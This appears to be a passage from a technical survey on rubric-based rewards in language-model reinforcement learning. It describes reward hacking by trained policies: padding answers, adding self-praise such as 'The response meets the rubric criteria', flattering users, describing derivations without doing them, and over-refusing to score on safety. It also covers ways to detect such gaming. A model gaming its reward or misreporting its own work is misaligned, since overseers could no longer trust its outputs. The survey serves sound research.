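In Viswanathan and colleagues' method, a judge model with 72 billion parameters scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every criterion. The method averages 25 scores per criterion to reduce noise. If a program can also check the criterion, its result counts as much as the judge's. The weighted scores determine which of two answers is better, and the policy trains on the pairs that differ most, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without sampling new answers during training.

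The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the checklist, and using the checklist gave better results on all five tests. The claim in the paper's title holds for the three tests of detailed instructions, but the reward model did better on the two tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

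In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to creative and emotional writing. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, some for single prompts and others for whole tasks or datasets, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples. Adding rubrics indiscriminately brought little improvement, so they tested each set before using it.

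Huang and colleagues also went beyond the weighted sum. A veto sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails a critical criterion. For the notice, a veto on false statements would give C and D a reward of zero, so D would no longer have a positive advantage. Saturation reduces the credit for further improvement on one criterion, which encourages the policy to improve on the others. They don't report what each of these changes contributed.

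The model's average score over seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 averaged 68.1. The largest gain, 13 points, came on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. The average gain on the other six was 3.9 points. Results on mathematics were similar or better after training, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 63.8 to 59.4.

Huang and colleagues found that training on rubrics for one kind of task can hurt performance on another. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, and training only on instruction following lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2. They therefore trained on strict constraints first and creative tasks second. Combining different kinds of reward can also help. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project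 in which using both answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

A rubric rewards only what it lists, as one of Huang and colleagues' examples illustrates. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no personal experiences, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The rubric for this style rewards a genuine-sounding voice, insight and concrete details, but has no criterion for whether the story is true.

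### When a rubric misleads the judge

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two models write rubrics for pairs of answers in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and a judge trained from the same model then chose the better answer with or without one. On 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad rubric, the judges' accuracy was:

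| Rubric | Tulu 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they separated the better answer from the worse one, so the way the groups were formed explains some of the contrast between them. The comparison still shows that judges follow bad criteria even when they would have chosen correctly without them. Random rubrics, which a small model wrote for itself, brought almost no benefit. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics helped judges of every size, but stronger models had written them from reference answers.

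A misleading rubric is particularly harmful in GRPO, because all rollouts of a prompt share it. Sampling more rollouts cannot average out the error.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognize misleading ones. For each pair of answers, they sampled 16 rubrics and kept the one that moved the judge furthest toward the correct answer and the one that moved it furthest toward the wrong answer. The trained judge ignores any rubric it considers misleading. This raised the Qwen3 judge's accuracy on the full RM-Bench test from 81.3% to 87.8%, above the 84.6% it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*OpenRubrics*) also train models to write rubrics, using a large collection of prompts with matching criteria.

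### Rubrics in released models

Moonshot AI used rubric rewards for creative writing and open-ended questions in Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a copy of the model was first trained on preference data to act as a judge, then compared pairs of the model's answers against three rubrics. A core rubric covered general values such as clarity and relevance, a second contained human-written criteria for particular kinds of instruction, and a third contained rules meant to prevent reward hacking. For instructions with explicit constraints, Moonshot AI also checked separately for false claims that an instruction had been followed.

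Kimi K2's judge can weigh the rubrics against its own preferences instead of applying a fixed formula, except for criteria that the developers make mandatory. This avoids having to tune weights, but a judge that starts as a copy of the policy may share its weaknesses. Moonshot kept training the judge on results from tasks with checkable answers so that its standards would keep up with the policy. Such tasks can correct its assessment of facts and reasoning more directly than its assessment of stories.

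Huang and colleagues also wrote criteria to prevent reward hacking in their released model, Rubicon-preview. After early runs produced suspiciously high rewards, they examined the answers and added a veto. An answer earns nothing if it opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise of itself, however good it is otherwise. They report that the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training.

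## How rubric rewards are gamed

A policy can raise its rubric reward without writing better answers. It can write text that leads the training judge to credit criteria the answer doesn't meet, or it can meet the listed criteria while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. A better judge helps with only the first problem. A May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues measures the two separately.

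### The design of the study

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, the collection of demanding criteria by Li, Zhao and colleagues. In each domain, they trained once with a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as held-out judges.

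Before training, the researchers compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of the held-out judges, using answers from the untrained policy. The table gives shares of all verdicts on single criteria:

| Candidate judge | Domain | Agrees | Credits wrongly | Rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
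| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The weaker judges mostly err by giving too much credit, which a policy can exploit. They remain common partly because they are much cheaper to run.

The study makes two comparisons. In the first, the training judge and the held-out judges score the same answers with the same rubric, so any difference in score comes from the judges. In the second, the held-out judges compare the same answers with and without the rubric. If their preference changes, the rubric is the likely cause.

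### Credit for things that are not there

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts per domain every 25 training steps. At each of these checkpoints, they looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. New credit counts as incorrect if all three held-out judges reject it:

exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credit ÷ weight of all new credit

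Suppose a policy is learning to write the water notice. At one checkpoint it writes only "We will be repairing a pipe," and the training judge credits the reason, for a reward of 2/12. At the next checkpoint it writes Answer H: "We will be repairing a pipe, so there will be no water on Tuesday morning. Please be prepared. Get in touch if you have questions." The training judge credits all four criteria, and the reward rises to 12/12.

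| Criterion | Weight | New credit | Held-out judges accepting it | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and time | 5 | Yes | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Reason | 2 | No | 3 of 3 | – |
| Storing water | 3 | Yes | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Contact | 2 | Yes | 1 of 3 | No |

The exploitation rate is (5 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2), or 80%. The credit for the contact doesn't count as incorrect because one of the three held-out judges accepts it.

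The measured rates were:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that none of the held-out judges could find in the answers. This share started at 39%, largely because the judge makes errors on ordinary text, so its rise is better evidence of gaming than its level. The weak judge's reward also kept climbing, while the reward computed from the held-out judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. This growing gap is further evidence of gaming, since the share of unsupported credit could rise merely because the policy runs out of real improvements.

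More capable policies also gamed the rubric. When the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the held-out judges scored the answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat, but the rate rose in both domains and at all three sizes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports policies that learned to satisfy the training judge without writing answers that a stronger judge considered better.

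HealthBench provided a further check, with its own criteria and with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On 1,000 of its conversations, the scores were:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper's text reports a 25% loss, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%. The final policy still scored clearly better than the untrained one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition of reward hacking compares a policy with its starting point, so by that definition HealthBench alone would not show reward hacking, only that training had stopped helping.

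The rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met." In medicine, the strong training judge scored 80.2, and the three held-out judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The held-out judges' unanimous rejections, which define incorrect credit, scored 80.5. These scores are so close that they give little reason to trust either side when the strong judge and the held-out judges disagree. Some of the 15% to 28% counted as incorrect credit may therefore be errors by the held-out judges. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the held-out judges are more likely to be right when they disagree with it.

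### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of incorrect credit. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each one and described in a sentence what the training judge had failed to check. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these descriptions into three types:

- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the answer provides only some of them. Answer H gives the day but not the hours. In nearly all of these cases, the judge accepted one required element and overlooked another.
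- **Implied content counted as stated (34.6%).** The judge infers something that the answer never says, as when it takes "Please be prepared" to mean that residents should store water. In about half of these cases, the main claim was there but a required explanation or qualification was missing.
- **Related content accepted for the exact claim (29.4%).** One medical criterion requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge that accepted "Pregnancy changes the blood" would have checked only the topic.

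The first type is surprising because every judge had been instructed to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, and evidently the judges did not always do so.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much incorrect credit as the strong one, but the shares of the three types were nearly the same under both and barely changed during training. The policies apparently produced more of the kind of text that judges already wrongly credited, rather than moving from one trick to another. These shares depend on how GPT-5.4 classified the cases, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the held-out judges whose rejections defined those cases.

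### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To isolate the effect of the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. The held-out judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. In 304 of the 432 pairs without a tie, they chose the trained model when using the rubric and the original model when judging without it.

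The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model covered more of what each question called for, but its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and contained more false claims.

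The instructions for judging without a rubric explain part of this result. They told judges to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, and two of the five separate ratings penalize padding directly. The factual correctness scale counts false claims instead of measuring their share, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same error rate. This is reasonable for medical advice, since a patient can act on any false claim, but it means the lower rating doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable.

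Training with a strong judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The damage was also smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the same medical policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points and the original model won 57% of untied pairs, compared with 82% on the other prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges didn't see them when they gave these ratings, so the milder result must come from something else, such as the kind of question.

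### Why faults are harder to list than contents

An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something and an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics, then compared how often the original and trained models met each kind:

| The criterion checks for | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
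|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Particular items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No other specified fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
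| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add. A sentence advising the reader to consult a doctor fits at the end of almost any medical answer.

A rubric that puts 90% of its weight on whether content is present works much like ROUGE's recall formula. Adding a sentence may meet another criterion and rarely undoes one already met. The rubric for the water notice has the same bias, which is why Answer D got full marks.

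Even careful rubric writers neglect faults because they are hard to list in advance. Writers can find the required contents in the request or a reference answer before training begins, but the possible faults are far more numerous and depend on what the policy will write. For example, a notice about a shut-off on Tuesday could name any of six wrong days, or give false advice about lead, boilers, pets or anything else. A single criterion against all false statements would avoid the need to list them but, as noted earlier, is hard to judge.

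New faults also appear as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) argues that fixed rubrics may be incomplete at the start and can become obsolete during training. Policies have learned to state in an answer that it meets the rubric, which few people writing a rubric for a chemistry question would think to forbid.

The evidence that presence-based criteria cause the decline in quality is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, which controls for prompt difficulty. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). So the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before. Absence-based criteria had no correlation with length.

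This fits the proposed mechanism, but satisfaction and length both rise over a training run, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. A direct test would train policies on rubrics with different proportions of the two kinds of criteria. The researchers suggest this kind of experiment as a next step.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found the same reversal in medicine but disputes the explanation. Its main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and three training runs per method. After training on a weighted sum, the smaller model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a second set of criteria, agreed on by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for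 the user, for example by stating clearly that the situation is an emergency. Told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

The study attributes this to the sum itself, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters. To test the idea before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

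| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so only the first edit had a clear effect. Removing an answer's most important advice and adding one medical term raises its reward by about six points.

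Further training runs partly support this explanation. When the researchers grouped the same criteria without rewording them, and gave a group's points only to answers that met every criterion in it, the score on the physician criteria ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter, with points summed as usual, left the score at 27.1, so length alone did not cause the loss.

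The two explanations are compatible, because a rubric can leave out serious faults and also let easy points replace essential ones. Grouping left about two-thirds of the loss, and the needless test is not penalized because no criterion forbids it, which is the gap Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows that rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. Two judges compared the original 4-billion-parameter model with models trained on rubrics for four kinds of task, without seeing the rubrics. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the original model won:

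| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

For writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't settle why, but they suggest that the models trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it. Added terms and disclaimers earn more reward in medicine than in most tasks, so results from medical rubrics may overstate the risk for stories or essays.

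The two judges in the science comparison reached opposite conclusions about the same answers, so a verdict given without a rubric can depend almost entirely on which model is the judge. This is less of a concern in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison, where each of the three judges separately preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts. But neither study had people compare the trained policies' answers with the original models', so the judges might share a bias against long answers that patients or doctors don't have.

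### Self-praise

Judges sometimes credit an answer for saying that it is good. Huang and colleagues had to add a veto against this. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior from early experiments at Meta, where the policy added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers and misled the judge into giving high rewards. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

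*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured rubric gaming on science questions. A model first received supervised training on answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then reinforcement learning with a rubric reward. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One task asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The model's answer described a derivation without giving one, ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and received full marks. A model prepared differently wrote out actual formulas and received 0.648.

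The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to credit mere claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its reward had depended on such claims. The judge could evidently detect them when told to look, but its original instructions did not mention them.

The policy may have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning, when it trained on the larger model's complete answers. The larger model was instructed to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but some of its answers may still have claimed compliance. Reinforcement learning would then have made these claims more common. The policy with different preparation had learned to match the larger model's word probabilities while writing its own answers, and had never trained on that model's complete answers. After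 the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score.

In a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, the policy still learned to game the rubric by writing outlines of answers, which earned credit without containing the required content.

Shan and Shao describe a milder version of the same exploit, in which a policy repeats a rubric's key words. For example, when a criterion asks for safe advice, the policy writes "I have ensured safety" without making the advice any safer.

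### Flattery and padding

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite six earlier projects that encountered flattery, self-praise, excessive length or other exploits of the judge. They also add known biases to a judge to study how policies find them.

A rubric can also reward flattery even when the judge applies it correctly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines rubrics based on values that sound harmless. Its supportiveness rubric rewards responses that "validate" the user's views and penalizes those that "challenge the user's position." Its social harmony rubric rewards avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." If a user insisted that boiling removes lead from water, an accurate judge using the social harmony rubric would have to prefer an answer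 that didn't correct the mistake.

Pursuing one value too far can also harm another. Shan and Shao give the example of a policy that refuses legitimate requests because refusing scores well on safety, even though it makes the policy less helpful.

Padding is the most widely documented of these exploits, and it works under both kinds of failure. Longer answers can meet more presence-based criteria, and they give a careless judge more text to mistake for the required content. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, while science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. A study by He and colleagues also found that overlong answers could mislead the judge into giving high rewards, even though answers had to meet every criterion and got no partial credit.

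## Testing a reward before training and watching it during training

To find many of the exploits described so far, researchers read answers or paid for stronger judges, often after the run had ended. A developer can find some weaknesses before training by using the reward to score text written to exploit it. Others appear only once the policy writes answers nobody anticipated, so the developer also needs to watch the run.

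### Tests before training

The easiest test needs only a handful of answers that are bad in different ways. For the water notice, these could be B, C, D, F, G and H, and each should score well below a good notice. ROUGE-1 fails because B, C and D all score higher than A, the good paraphrase. The program checks fail on F, which is just the five numbers, and the rubric without a penalty fails on D. This test needs no human labels, because whoever writes the answers knows what is wrong with each one. Another useful test is to score answers against the wrong reference. BLEURT gave 0.83 to a German hotel review when the reference was an unrelated sentence about sunshine, and a project should not start training with a reward that gives scores like that.

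A reward should also do clearly better than a trivial rule such as "longer is better." On Chang and colleagues' pairs of answers, BLEU's agreement with users was only nine percentage points higher than that rule's. Other rules to try are "more headings" and "contains a disclaimer." If one of them does about as well as the reward, the reward may be measuring little else, and the policy will probably learn to follow the rule. A harder test uses only pairs in which the longer answer is worse, because a reward that mostly counts words will get nearly all of them wrong.

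For a rubric, the most useful figure is how often the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Overall agreement can hide this. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the held-out judges on medical answers, two of the candidates looked almost interchangeable:

| Candidate judge | Agrees | Credits wrongly | Rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
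| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5-mini agrees slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B but gives about one and a half times as much false credit. Wrong rejections slow learning by withholding reward from good answers, while a policy can learn to produce more of whatever earns false credit, so GPT-OSS-20B is probably the safer of the two. The rate of false credit also depends on the subject. GPT-5-nano wrongly credited 7.7% of verdicts in medicine and 13.0% in science.

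A developer without stronger judges can measure false credit by using answers whose faults are known. "Water off Tuesday" meets none of the four criteria in the notice's rubric, so any credit it receives is false. Grading fifty such answers would give a rough false-credit rate for each criterion and show which criteria need rewording or splitting.

### Why agreement with human labels does not protect a reward

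Developers usually validate a learned reward by measuring how often it agrees with labels it didn't train on. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward can agree almost perfectly with such labels and still ruin the policy.

They turned Sudoku into a writing task. A small model receives the first 36 to 80 of a grid's 81 numbers, row by row, and writes the rest. A program can check whether the finished grid is valid, so true quality is known exactly. The reward, however, came from a neural network trained on grids labeled as valid or invalid, much as a reward model learns from rated answers. In each experiment, the researchers built a different flaw into the labeled data:

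| Flaw in the labeled data | Reward's accuracy on unseen labels | Average reward in training | Valid grids in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few wrong labels | 99.3% | Rose above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| A shortcut that predicts the label | 99.9% | About 0.96 | About 7% |
| Some kinds of grid missing | 96.5% | Rose above 0.8 | Under 10% |

Out of a million grids, 500 invalid ones were labeled "valid." All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the million did. The reward then accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 from outside that set. Soon after training began, the policy started producing grids that ended in 7, and eventually about 85% of its grids did. A model that imitated the grids labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly, so the bad labels did far less harm without reinforcement learning.

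The accuracy figure could not reveal this problem because the unseen labels came from the same data and contained the same mistakes, so agreeing with a mistake counted as correct. The same could happen with notices if tired annotators approved every text that ended "Thank you for your patience."

In the next experiment, every label was correct, but the data contained a natural spurious correlation: 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among their last nine, which a valid grid never has. A rule that checked only those nine numbers would have been right about 99.95% of the time on this data, slightly more often than the reward. Comparing the reward with trivial rules like this one could have exposed the weakness.

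In the first 1,500 training steps, 91% of the policy's grids had no repeats at the end, and 92.8% of those grids were invalid. The invalid grids received an average reward of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the valid ones.

Real data contains such patterns too. Pang and colleagues trained a reward to predict whether each word in a Chinese-to-English translation was error-free, using translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had reasonably marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, since an ellipsis is rarely what is wrong with a sentence. As the translation model trained on this reward, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the supervised model it started from.

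In another run, the policy favored the word "conduct," which made up only 0.01% of the labeled words, but about 95% of its uses were marked error-free. The model wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" where the reference said they had reported evidence of a virus. Yet another run favored "in accordance with." Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such expression would only lead the policy to another, possibly less noticeable one.

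A reward trained on labeled data can fail on outputs unlike that data. In the last Sudoku experiment, every labeled grid ended in 1, so training did not determine how the reward should score grids ending in other numbers. The reward wrongly accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers, but only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1.

The same thing happened with a reward for summaries that had to be faithful to several articles at once. The shortest summary annotators had rated had seven tokens, but after training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two or fewer. Like "Water off Tuesday," a nearly empty summary contradicts nothing.

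BLEURT had a similar gap. Of the 247,157 rated translations that Pang and colleagues examined, only 58 were highly repetitive (over 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats). For long source texts, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and those with little repetition 42.3. Training on BLEURT raised the test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long texts became more repetitive. A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem.

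Pang and colleagues used small models and, for Sudoku, flaws they designed themselves. They present the results as proof that such failures occur, not as an estimate of how often. But the cause doesn't depend on model size. A reward's accuracy is an average over text chosen for labeling, and training changes which text the reward has to score. Testing the reward on deliberately bad answers helps only if they include the kind it wrongly scores highly. A thousand invalid grids ending in 7 would expose the first flaw immediately, but a developer would build that test only after suspecting that the final 7 affects the score.

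### Grading the same answers with two judges

During training, a developer can have a second judge grade the policy's answers at regular intervals. The study that introduced *Rubric Dropout*, a method for changing the reward, did this in a run with the unmodified reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers against the same physician-written criteria. The held-out judge costs about 20 times as much, so it is too expensive to grade every rollout but affordable for 30 evaluations in 600 steps.

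Both scores rose at first. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%, which widened the gap between the two from 29 to 44 points. On the training prompts, the reward averaged 98% over those last 200 steps, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the run was almost perfect.

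The decline was steeper in science, where the held-out score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit.

At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge credited 41.5% of the positive criteria when the held-out judge did not, and rejected only 2.5% that the held-out judge accepted. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test before training, the same judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts. The two studies used different policies, criteria and held-out judges, so training explains only part of the difference. The difference is still a reason not to treat a false-credit rate measured before training as an upper limit.

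### What a widening gap can and cannot prove

The useful evidence is that one score fell while the other rose. The size of the gap proves little, because the held-out judge may be too strict. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers goes from 40 to 50 and then back to 45. A judge that always adds 20 points gives scores of 60, 70 and 65, and one that always subtracts 10 gives 30, 40 and 35. With constant errors like these, the two scores rise and fall together. They can move in opposite directions only if at least one judge's error changes as the policy changes.

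The training judge is the more likely source, because the policy is learning to raise that judge's score. But the held-out judge's error could also change. If it gave long lists low scores, for example, and the policy wrote more of them over time, the held-out score would fall even if the answers were no worse. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the two curves cannot rule this out, but cites the empty templates as evidence that the training judge is the source. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the held-out score also fell from its peak in both subjects at all three model sizes, although nearly every setting had only one run.

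A more basic limitation of the method is that both judges apply the same rubric. If no criterion covers D's false claim about lead, two accurate judges will both give D full marks, and their scores will never diverge. To catch such errors, the held-out judge should also compare some answers with the starting model's without seeing the rubric, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' other comparison.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

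Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, the share of new credit that all held-out judges reject, requires three frontier models at every checkpoint. They also developed a measure that needs only the policy, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how close the policy's ordinary behavior is to what it would do if it could read the rubric. At each checkpoint, they calculate it as follows:

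1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. The policy computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still in its instructions.
3. It computes the same average again, given only the prompt.
4. The gap is the second average minus the first, averaged over all the answers.

Suppose the policy, when given the rubric, writes a notice that includes a contact and a reminder to store water. The notice's average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, a gap of −0.5. If training teaches the policy to include these details without being told, the figure without the rubric might rise to −1.0, which narrows the gap to −0.1. A gap of zero would mean the rubric makes no difference to how the policy answers. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between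 answering with the rubric and answering without it.

The measure depends on the policy writing good answers when it has the rubric. In the medical run with the weak training judge, the held-out judges scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, including the one before training, and ordinary answers always scored at least 0.45 lower. The answers written with the rubric are therefore a stable target. Ordinary answers get closer to it as the policy learns the required content, but presumably not as it learns phrases that only mislead the training judge.

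Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the held-out judges' score. Any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the highest held-out score. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Longer answers cannot explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

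A developer can therefore save checkpoints and keep the one where the gap is closest to zero. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes:

| Policy | Step with the best gap | Step with the best held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | 325 | 400 |

Checkpoints chosen this way scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on held-out reward, while those chosen by the training judge's reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The benefit was small because held-out reward fell only slightly after its peak. The benefit could be much larger in a run that declines as steeply as the science run in *Rubric Dropout*.

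The gap doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the held-out judges mostly preferred the original model when they judged without the rubric. The gap still kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, which on its own suggests that training should continue.

### Adding a known bias to the reward

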